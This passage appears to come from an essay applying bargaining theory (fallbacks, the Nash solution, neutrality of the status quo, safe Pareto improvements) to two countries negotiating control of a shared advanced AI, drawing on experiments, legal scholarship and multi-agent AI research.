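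Earlier experiments found similar results. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) assigned the fallbacks at random, and people responded about 40 per cent as much as predicted when they made single demands and about 60 per cent as much when they exchanged offers. In an experiment by Fischer and colleagues (2007), people responded roughly three quarters as much as predicted. A later comparison by Feltovich suggests that people press only a little harder when they have worked for their position.

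These experiments all involved small sums. Moderate changes in the stakes made no real difference in the 2013 experiment, but nobody has tested stakes comparable to control of an advanced AI. A government might well fight harder over 3 units of the AI's work than a student does over 30p.

### The pull of an even split

Much of the missing response comes from pairs who split the money in half. When neither fallback was above £5, 54 per cent of the agreements between people who made single demands were exactly even, as were 42 per cent of those between people who exchanged offers. When one fallback was above £5, the figures dropped to 5 and 8 per cent. A person with a fallback of £4.50 gains 50p from an even split, but a person with £5.50 loses 50p, and very few people would accept that.

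One explanation is that half is easy to guess. Two people who must name their demands at the same time, without talking, will both end up with their fallbacks if they ask for too much. Each therefore looks for a number the other is likely to have in mind, and £5 is the obvious one. This fits the table, since people relied less on the even split when they could exchange offers and find out what the other would accept.

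The other explanation is fairness, and guessing does not easily explain some of the evidence for it. Anbarci and Feltovich describe an experiment by Güth and colleagues (2001) in which one person could demand either 85 per cent of the money or one smaller share, and the other could only accept or refuse. People demanded 85 per cent less often when the smaller share was exactly 50 per cent than when it was 45 or 55. Someone who only wanted to be generous should have liked 45 at least as much as 50. In a similar experiment by Falk and colleagues (2003), people turned down a demand for 80 per cent much more often when the other person could have asked for half instead.

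The pull towards an equal split can be even stronger when people bargain face to face. Hoffman and Spitzer (1982) gave one person in each pair a fallback of about 80 per cent of the money and the other almost nothing. Many pairs still split the money equally, so the stronger person got much less than they would have by refusing. But the pairs sat together and had to sign a record of the deal, so embarrassment may partly explain the equal splits. In a second experiment in 1985, some participants won the stronger position in a game of skill and read instructions saying that it was fine to use their advantage. On average, they still took less than their fallback.

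Two governments probably wouldn't be so generous, since each would have to explain the loss at home. They might also disagree about what an even split is, since one may want equal shares per country and the other equal shares per person. These experiments had only two people in each bargain. With ten principals and several possible alliances, there may be no obvious split.

### Leaving for something better

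The Aberdeen participants got their fallbacks if time ran out. Other experiments let one side leave for something better, which is closer to A walking out to build its own AI. Suppose two people are dividing £10 and one can leave with £3. Treating the £3 as a fallback gives that person £6.50, a prediction known as split-the-difference. The outside-option rule, which experimenters call deal-me-out, gives £5. If the person could leave with £6, the two predictions would be £8 and £6.

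*An Outside Option Experiment* tested these two predictions against each other, and deal-me-out performed well by comparison. Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič (2015), in *Honesty and Informal Agreements*, reached a similar result for agreements that rest on the parties' honesty. They assumed that people want to keep their word but find it hard to resist temptation, and adapted each prediction in two ways. A version of deal-me-out that allows for temptation clearly performed best. This result matters for two states, which may have no court above them to enforce their agreements.

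The Aberdeen results don't fit deal-me-out, which predicts zero in the top row of the table. The deadline is probably the reason. A person who held out in Aberdeen got the fallback without having to walk away, so the fallback was also the result of a deadlock, and in that case the theory predicts that people will split the difference.

The results of Kahn and Murnighan's (1993) *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* are a reason not to trust either formula too far. They varied the outside option along with the cost of delay, the risk of breakdown and who moved first, which gave 32 versions of the game. The data largely refuted the exact predictions. People without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and those with one seemed to expect this. Still, where the theory predicted a bigger difference between two versions, behaviour usually differed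 more too. Anbarci and Feltovich estimate that the response was between 48 and 88 per cent of the predicted size, depending on the measure.

How a party got its outside option may also matter. Morita and Servátka (2014) studied a seller who could pay to improve an outside option before dealing with a buyer. The seller should invest if both care only about money, but the results broadly supported the idea that the buyer may see the investment as opportunism and become less generous. If A starts a solo AI during the talks, A may improve its outside option but lose some of B's goodwill, and the half-surplus rule counts only the improvement.

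### Divorce and child benefit

Legal reforms have changed the fallback for millions of people at once, with far more than £10 at stake. From the late 1960s, many American states introduced unilateral divorce, which lets either spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. They did so in different years, so researchers can compare states that had changed their law with states that hadn't yet.

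In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, Stevenson and Wolfers (2006) found that female suicide fell by 8 to 16 per cent in the states that made the change. Domestic violence fell by roughly 30 per cent, and the number of women murdered by their partners by 10 per cent. Some of these declines must have come from violent marriages ending. But the new law could also help a wife who stayed, because her husband now knew that she could leave.

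None of these figures measures a share of a surplus, so they aren't a test of the half-surplus rule. But they show that a fallback can change how people live together even when nobody uses it.

Most couples who quarrel about money stay married and stop cooperating for a while, with each spouse spending what he or she controls. *Separate Spheres Bargaining and the Marriage Market* (Lundberg and Pollak, 1993) proposed this uncooperative marriage, rather than divorce, as the fallback. The choice between these fallbacks affects who should receive a family's benefits. A mother who would keep the children after a divorce would then get the child benefit anyway, so paying it to her during the marriage improves her position if the fallback is an uncooperative marriage, but not if it is divorce.

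In the late 1970s, Britain replaced a tax allowance that mostly raised fathers' take-home pay with a cash benefit paid to mothers. Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997) found in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?* that families with children then spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's. This points to the uncooperative marriage as a fallback. The evidence is weaker than for divorce because the policy changed across the whole country at about the same time, while other things were also changing.

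A and B face the same question about what would happen if they failed to agree. If they would continue to coexist uneasily, what each controls in the meantime matters more than the AI it could build after a final break. Unlike couples, who can bargain again next week, A and B may find it very hard to reopen a deal that fixes an AI's goals, so each has more reason to hold out for a good one.

### School budgets and suspicious voters

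In some American school districts, the board proposes a budget and the voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level set in advance. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out what a board would do if it wanted as much money as possible.

In an invented example, the deciding voter wants to spend $10 million and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the budget reverts to $8 million after a rejected proposal, the board can get almost $12 million, because the voter slightly prefers that to $8 million. If it reverts to $6 million, the board can get almost $14 million. A low fallback meant to punish extravagant boards would therefore help them. Romer and Rosenthal later studied districts in Oregon and found that this account fitted spending there better than the assumption that voters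 get the budget they want.

The fallback has twice as much effect here as under the half-surplus rule, because the board makes a single offer and keeps the whole gain from agreement. If A's engineers drafted the shared AI's goals and B could only accept or reject them, B would get little more than its fallback.

B might also refuse a good deal because it can't tell that the deal is good. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) models a proposer who knows which policies are possible and a responder who often can't evaluate the one on offer. Its main example has eight possible policies, and the responder has a one in four chance of understanding the proposal. In 84 per cent of cases the proposer offers a policy that would benefit both sides, but the responder accepts only 34 per cent of proposals. Otherwise the status quo remains, mostly because the responder fears that the proposer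 has picked a policy that suits only himself.

The proposer in this example would do about 55 per cent better by letting chance pick the policy, because the responder would then have no reason to be suspicious. Ali and colleagues also suggest that American senators might have trusted the Treaty of Versailles more if Woodrow Wilson had involved them in designing it. The example comes from a model, not from measurement, but it describes a real danger for A and B. If only A's engineers understand the draft, both countries may end up with the fallback.

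### When software does the bargaining

Governments may use AI to prepare for talks like these, for example by predicting how the other side would react to a better or worse fallback. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested how well language models predict people's choices in bargaining and other games. It compared 120 pairs of models. Each pair had a base model, trained only to predict text, and an aligned version of it, trained further to give answers that people approve of.

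In games with several rounds, the base model predicted people's behaviour better than the aligned model in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In bargaining games alone, it did better in 75 comparisons and worse in 4. Telling the models to think like a selfish or fair-minded person barely changed the result. The aligned models did better on single-round games and on the first round of longer ones, where people stay closer to textbook behaviour. Shapira and colleagues think that alignment teaches a model how people believe they should behave, which is a poor guide once people start bluffing and retaliating. If a government asked an ordinary chatbot how B would respond to a threat, the chatbot might predict a milder response than B would actually give.

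These results are about predicting people, and a model that predicts people well may bargain quite differently from them. They also don't show how people or models respond to a better fallback. In the bargaining game, both players got nothing if they failed to agree. In a separate game about the price of a good, a player could leave and trade with someone else, but only at a price that brought no gain.

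A procedure that computes the Nash solution takes full account of the fallbacks. With linear values and fallbacks of 20 and 0, it gives A 60 units every time, where people might have settled on 57 or 53. It makes no adjustment towards an even split or for how A came by its 20. A country therefore has a reason to prefer the formula to human negotiators if its fallback is strong, and the reverse if it is weak.

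But negotiators also fail to agree. Every pair in Aberdeen could have gained from a deal, yet 20 per cent of those that exchanged offers and 38 per cent of those that made single demands ended up with their fallbacks. A formula with the right fallbacks would have given every pair a deal.

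## Who gains under each fallback, and whether any is neutral

In Aberdeen, everyone could see which fallbacks were right, because the experimenters paid them out. Countries A and B have nobody to do that for them. Here is how each fallback, with its invented figures, divided the 100 units of the shared AI's work:

| Fallback | A gets | B gets | Who tends to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world before the AI | 52 | 48 | Principals that already hold a lot |
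| The world without the AI | 49 | 51 | Principals that are growing, or content as they are |
| Solo AIs | 77.5 | 22.5 | Principals that could build a strong AI alone |
| Solo AIs as outside options | 60 | 40 | Strong builders, but only if leaving beats bargaining |
| Solo AIs with gains from harm removed (Gauthier's proviso) | 69.5 | 30.5 | Strong builders that do little harm |
| Equal shares of computing power | 57.5 | 42.5 | Principals that get the most out of their machines |
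| Equal chance of control | 50 | 50 | Principals that tolerate risk, or that others fear |
| Anti-utopia point | 50 | 50 | Neither country, with this list of options |
| Anti-utopia point after one harmful option is added | 70 | 30 | Principals that the added option doesn't hurt |

Most of these splits would change if the invented figures did. The 49–51 split is the most sensitive. B gets more only because it would have reached 14 units without the AI, and if it had reached 10, A would have got 51. The 50–50 split under equal chance is much less sensitive, because it holds for any two principals that value units linearly, could use all the work and wouldn't use it to hurt each other.

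If neither country's fallback payoff is negative, the most either country can get from the deal is 50 units plus half the total of the two payoffs. Present holdings total 16 units, so under that fallback neither country can get more than 58, however unequally the holdings are divided. The solo AIs total 65 units, so under that fallback one country could get as much as 82.5. A and B should therefore care much more about who could build an AI than about who owns which data centre today.

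The gap widens if the shared AI turns out to be worth 1,000 units. Using present holdings as the fallback would then give A 502 units and B 498. If the solo AIs also became ten times as valuable, which seems likely, using them as the fallback would give A 775 units and B 225.

If A can really get 60 units by building alone, it will turn down the five deals in the table that give it less.

### Four meanings of "neutral"

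A government that wants a particular fallback will probably call it neutral. The word could mean that the fallback treats the principals alike, that using it requires no contested value judgement, that no principal can shift it to its own advantage, or that everyone would accept it before knowing their own position.

Treating principals alike can be a very weak requirement. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) calls a standard of fairness impartial if swapping the players' labels doesn't change it. Every fallback in the table meets this condition. If B had the strong AI industry and A the weak one, A and B would swap 77.5 and 22.5.

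A stricter test is whether each principal gets the same starting point whatever its circumstances. Equal chance passes this test. Equal shares give each country the same share of the machines, but not the same output from them. The anti-utopia point passes for A and B until somebody adds an option that is worse for one of them than the existing ones. Present holdings, the forecast without the AI and the solo AIs all fail because they start from the differences between A and B.

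Even equal chance depends on who counts as one principal, because A could split in two and hold two tickets out of three. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this problem for moral theories by using the weighted Nash formula. Two identical theories with weights of 0.3 have the same influence as one with a weight of 0.6, because

x^0.3 × x^0.3 = x^0.6.

Principals could similarly fix their weights before the talks and require the successors of any principal that splits to divide its original weight and chance in the lottery. This would stop A from gaining by splitting up, but someone would have to set the weights, and they would again have to choose between weighting countries equally and weighting people equally.

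The other fallbacks need judgements of their own, and most of them give principals some way to cheat:

| Fallback | Judgement it requires | How a principal could shift it |
|---|---|---|
| The world before the AI | Which holdings deserve respect, and on what date | Seize or stockpile resources before the date |
| The world without the AI | How far ahead to look, and whether need should weaken a claim | Exaggerate its growth or contentment |
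| Solo AIs | Whether the power to build deserves a reward, and what counts as harm | Bluff, threaten or start building |
| Equal shares | Equal in what, and among whom | Split into several principals |
| Equal chance | Who gets a chance, and whether hostile wishes count | Split, or encourage hatred at home |
| Anti-utopia point | Which options belong on the list | Add an option that hurts the others |

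The middle column applies to the solo AIs too. What each country could build is a question of fact, but an arbitrator who uses that fact to decide what A and B should sign has judged that a country able to build alone deserves more.

The candidates do differ in the right-hand column. Under equal chance, B could gain 25 units by pretending to hate A. Under the anti-utopia point, A gained 20 units by adding one harmful option. A would gain 10 by claiming that its solo AI was worth 80 units instead of 60. If the fallback is the world as it stood on a past date, nobody can change it. The principals can still argue over the records and the law, as they did over the data centre in the disputed province, but only 2 units of the final deal depended on that. The world before the AI is therefore the hardest fallback to manipulate, provided the principals don't choose the date after someone has prepared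 for it.

### Is leaving things alone neutral?

The world before the AI also looks like the most neutral fallback, because using it can feel like making no choice. In his 1987 article *Lochner's Legacy*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacked the idea that keeping the status quo is neutral. The title refers to a 1905 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours.

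According to *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (Bernstein, 2003), Sunstein argued that the Lochner-era Supreme Court treated the market as part of nature, even though judge-made law had shaped it. The justices used that market as the baseline for judging what the government did, so redistributive laws looked like interference and leaving things alone looked neutral. Sunstein thought this was a deeper mistake than being too ready to overrule legislatures, which is the usual criticism of the Court in that period.

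An article in Boston Review describes how the reformers of the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's programme of the 1930s, rejected that baseline. They argued that wages and hours already resulted from legal rules on property, contracts and liability. The government was therefore already involved, and a minimum wage replaced one set of legal choices with another.

Sunstein argues in *The Partial Constitution* that public debate should not treat the status quo as neutral. *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes*, Bennett's review of the book, quotes the resulting demand that whatever a government does, including leaving things as they are, it must do for a reason that serves the public.

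The same reasoning applies to A's 10 units. They belong to A because of its property law, its patents and its permits for power stations, and perhaps because its export controls kept B from buying chips. The 60 units that A could make alone depend on even more decisions of this kind. An arbitrator who starts from either figure lets those decisions settle part of the deal, and owes B an explanation. (Roemer's tests of exploitation left a similar choice open, since the answer depended on what people could take with them when they withdrew.)

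Bernstein disputes the history, arguing that the justices did not see judge-made law as part of nature and were not trying to preserve an existing distribution of wealth. Sunstein (2003), in *Reply*, answered that *Lochner's Legacy* was not a work of legal history. He called Bernstein's article an extremely valuable addition but thought its account incomplete. This dispute hardly matters for A and B, because their holdings rest on law whatever judges believed in 1905.

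A better reply accepts that the status quo needs reasons and offers some. Sunstein himself gives several in a passage that Bennett quotes. Protecting what people already own gives them stability, lets them plan and invest based on what they expect to keep, and makes them less dependent on the whims of the state. Bennett finds this hard to reconcile with Sunstein's professed disdain for the status quo. I think the two are reasonably consistent if, as Sunstein says, he objects only to using the status quo without a reason.

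Another reason to let A and B keep what they each hold is that they can do so without fighting, whereas changing who holds it may take force. International law protects existing control during a dispute for much the same reason.

Some people also value existing things because they exist. Nebel argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that preferring the status quo can be fully rational, and that one may reasonably favour existing valuable things over possible replacements. This could justify B in asking for extra protection for its language or its old forests. The argument is much weaker for data centres, which people value for what they produce.

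But expectations, peace and attachment are only reasons not to take away what people have. Every deal in the first table already avoids that, since A never gets less than 49 units and B never less than 22.5, far above the 10 and 6 they hold today. A needs a reason why a country that holds 4 units more today should also get 4 units more of something new, and none of these provides one.

### Bargaining over the fallback

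If A and B can't agree on a fallback, they could bargain over it, but the same differences over fairness are likely to get in the way. Stastny and colleagues studied such differences between software agents by training them separately and then having them interact, as might happen if two companies each built a system to negotiate for them.

One of their games is a variant of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to go to the same concert but prefer different composers. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. In the lopsided variant, always choosing Bach gives the highest total score, while always choosing Stravinsky maximizes the lower of the two players' scores. Tossing a coin between the two gives the highest Nash product. Each of these options can therefore be defended on a reasonable principle.

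Separately trained agents usually cooperated in games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the lopsided games, they did slightly worse when both aimed at the same standard of fairness, and much worse when they aimed at different ones. In another game, where agents collect coins on a grid, some agents mistook the other's standard for cheating and punished it.

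The agents knew each other's rewards, including what both would lose if they failed to coordinate. So agreeing on the consequences of failure is not enough to prevent it.

Stastny and colleagues then built agents that accept several standards. When such an agent notices that its opponent is following a different standard, it picks again from those it accepts. Cooperation now failed only when the two agents had no standard in common. But a stubborn opponent can exploit a flexible agent, because an agent that accepts two standards ends up following whichever one its opponent insists on.

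Suppose A's negotiating system accepts only the solo AIs as the fallback, and B's accepts only equal chance. They demand 77.5 and 50 units respectively, which is more than the shared AI can provide, so the countries build separately and get 60 and 5. If both systems also accept the outside-option reading, they can agree on 60–40. But if A's system still accepts only the solo AIs and B's will accept either 50–50 or 77.5–22.5, A gets 77.5. Each government therefore has a reason to send an inflexible system and hope that the other sends a flexible one.

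Stastny and colleagues mention that agents could also have higher-order norms, meaning rules for settling disagreements about rules. The agents might disagree about those too, which would raise the same problem one level higher.

A and B face the same disagreement when they bargain over which fallback to use. They can choose the solo AIs, which lead to a 77.5–22.5 split, equal chance, which leads to 50–50, or something in between. They are still dividing the same 100 units, and they need another fallback in case they can't agree on this one. If they would then build alone, an equal split of the surplus gives A 77.5 again. B will answer that talks about the fallback should start from equal chance, which gives 50–50 again and leaves the two positions 27.5 units apart, as they are at every level.

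The commenter on Diffractor's proposal hoped that each round would narrow the range. That could happen if the negotiators got tired or ran out of time, but then a country that could wait longer would gain.

### Choosing before anyone knows their position

Another approach is to ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, an idea best known from the philosopher John Rawls. They would know how the world works but not who they would be.

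Someone who was equally likely to end up in A's or B's position, and who valued units linearly, wouldn't care which row of the first table applied, because every deal in that table divides 100 units and so the average is always 50. People behind the veil would have reason to prefer one fallback to another only if they were cautious or the talks might fail.

The table assumes that talks fail one time in five, as they did for the Aberdeen pairs who exchanged offers, and that the fallback then takes effect. It shows the average result for someone who doesn't know which country is theirs. It also shows how many guaranteed units a cautious person, who scores units by their square root, would consider as good as facing that uncertainty.

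| Fallback | Average result | Worth to a cautious person |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chance of control | 50 | 44 |
| Equal shares of computing power | 47.5 | 47 |
| Solo AIs | 46.5 | 41 |
| The world without the AI | 42.6 | 41 |
| The world before the AI | 41.6 | 39 |

Equal chance has the best average because the lottery always gives somebody the whole AI, so none of its work is lost. A cautious person would prefer equal shares, which lose some of the AI's work but give everyone something. The world before the AI comes last because the two countries lose 84 of the 100 units if they fail to agree. The anti-utopia point isn't in the table because it could never take effect.

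The lottery no longer scores highest if the principals are hostile to each other. If each country would ruin the other if it won, and scores its own ruin at −100, the average result of an equal-chance lottery drops from 50 to 40. Cederborg's objection therefore also applies behind the veil of ignorance, where anyone might turn out to be the heretic.

People behind the veil would also know that whichever country had the strong industry could get 60 units by building alone and would refuse anything less. If they couldn't bind that country in advance, a cautious person would choose 60–40, the most even split it would accept. They would also need to know whether they had an equal chance of being either country or an equal chance of being any citizen. With 300 million people in A and 30 million in B, a random citizen has a ten in eleven chance of living in A, and so would have little reason to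 favour an even split between the countries.

A and B already know which country they are, so A can reasonably ask why it should act as if it didn't. The two could create a partial veil of ignorance by agreeing now on the fallback for an AI they might build in twenty years, when either could be ahead, but this wouldn't help with an AI they want to build next year.

### Averaging the candidates

An arbitrator could also average the candidate fallbacks instead of choosing one. The average of the six basic candidates, which exclude the outside-option reading, the correction for harm and the added harmful option, is 29.5 units for A and 17.5 for B. The resulting deal gives A 56 units and B 44. Averaging the six deals gives the same result.

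Neither country now has to win the argument, but they can still disagree about which cases to include. A could ask to add the case where only A builds, which gave it 80.5 units and would raise the average to 59.5. B could ask to add the case where B is content without the AI, which gave A only 36 units and would lower the average to about 53.

Taking the median, the middle value of the list, makes such additions less useful. The median of the six deals gives A 51 units. A's addition would raise this to 52, and B's would lower it to 50.

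A would still refuse both 51 and 56 if it could get 60 on its own. B might object to averaging on principle, since someone who thinks A's power to build gives it no claim has no reason to give that claim a sixth of the weight. Averaging still depends on the contested judgements behind the six fallbacks, and it adds another about how much each should count.

### One bargain or several

Even principals who agreed on a fallback would have to decide how much to settle at once. Jenny, who faced two moral choices, did much better by treating them as one problem than by tossing a coin for each. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this as a difficulty for the whole Nash approach. Nobody can bargain over every future decision together, and there is no privileged way to divide them into smaller problems. A usable method should give much the same answer under many different divisions. The Nash solution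 doesn't, but its main rival, which averages the theories' scores weighted by confidence, does so as long as the theories agree that the issues are separable.

Jenny's two theories disagreed about which choice mattered more. But A and B can get different results from separate talks even if they value every unit of work alike, at least when their solo AIs are outside options. As an invented example, suppose half of the shared AI's work is in chip design and half in farming. A's solo AI would be worth 45 units in chip design but 15 in farming. While the talks continue, A has 5 units in each field and B has 3.

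If the countries negotiate over everything together, A gets 60 units, the value of its outside option. If they negotiate over each field separately, and A can leave one set of talks without leaving the other, the result is different:

| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design, settled separately | 45 | 5 |
| Farming, settled separately | 26 | 24 |
| Both fields, settled separately | 71 | 29 |
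| Both fields, settled together | 60 | 40 |

A's outside option decides the result in chip design but is too weak to matter in farming. If one negotiation covers both fields, A can't combine its strong outside option in chip design with a good deal in farming. A will therefore want two negotiations and B will want one, and neither choice is obviously neutral. If the solo AIs are the fallback instead, A gets 77.5 units whether there is one negotiation or two.

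Bennett found a similar difficulty in Sunstein's treatment of property. If officials weigh each new regulation separately, many small infringements may together destroy the security that property is supposed to give. If they weigh them all together, every new proposal reopens the old regulations, and people can't rely on anything.

### Making failure less costly

If no fallback is acceptable to everyone, the principals can still reduce the damage from failing to agree. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a safe Pareto improvement as a change to how parties bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. The parties can adopt such a change without agreeing on what would be fair.

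In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor AI. One demands half of the influence whatever happens, while the other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. The demands are incompatible, so the device goes off. The agents could instead adopt programs that make the same demands but add a condition. If the talks fail and both agents are running such programs, each tries to take over without using a doomsday device, which is still a conflict but a less destructive one.

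Under simulated conflict, the parties bargain as before, but if they fail, they simulate the war they would have fought and honour its result. Another method gives an AI a surrogate goal, a new goal that it cares about slightly more than its original one. An opponent then has a reason to threaten the surrogate goal instead. If the opponent carries out the threat, the people the AI serves lose nothing they value.

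If A and B failed to agree, they risked a race that would leave them with 35 and 2 units. With that fallback, the deal gave them 66.5 and 33.5. Suppose they now agree to build calmly if the talks fail, which would give them 60 and 5. Both would then do better than in the race. But if the procedure also calculates the deal from 60 and 5, A gets 77.5 units and B gets 22.5, 11 fewer than before, so B would be foolish to sign. B can safely sign only if the procedure still calculates the deal from 35 and 2, and 60 and 5 apply only when there is no deal. The fallback stipulated for the calculation would then deliberately differ from the one predicted to happen.

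Keeping them apart is hard because A's incentives have changed. Under the threat of a race, A would lose 31.5 units if the talks failed. With calm building, A would lose only 6.5, while B would still lose 28.5. A could therefore demand more than 66.5 with little to lose.

DiGiovanni expects parties to worry about this and to take part only if doing so doesn't lead the other side to demand more. One possible test is whether A demands what it would have demanded if B had not taken part. A stricter test is whether A demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that B would refuse. If A demands 60 per cent whether or not B takes part, but would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known that B would refuse, it passes the first test and fails the second. DiGiovanni leaves open which test the parties need.

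In earlier work, DiGiovanni and colleagues found conditions under which each party would choose the same improvement for itself, and none would end up worse off than if it had given in completely. Their results require that the parties commit independently, hold certain beliefs about those who refuse to take part, and can check how each other would have acted in different circumstances. Two AI systems might be able to make that check by reading each other's code, but two governments could not.

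The countries may also want different improvements on the race. A would like calm building, which gives A 60 units and B 5. B might propose giving each country 14 units more than it would get from a race, leaving A with 49 and B with 16. Both countries do better under either plan than in a race, but each gets 11 units more under its own plan. They would have to bargain over which plan to adopt, although these 11 units matter only if the main talks fail.

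Safe Pareto improvements of this kind are designed to leave bargaining power unchanged. They are easier to accept than a new fallback because a strong country gives up nothing by agreeing, but the agent with the doomsday device can still demand 80 per cent. Sunstein's objection also applies, since the improvement takes the existing balance of power as its baseline and gives the weaker party no reason to think it fair.
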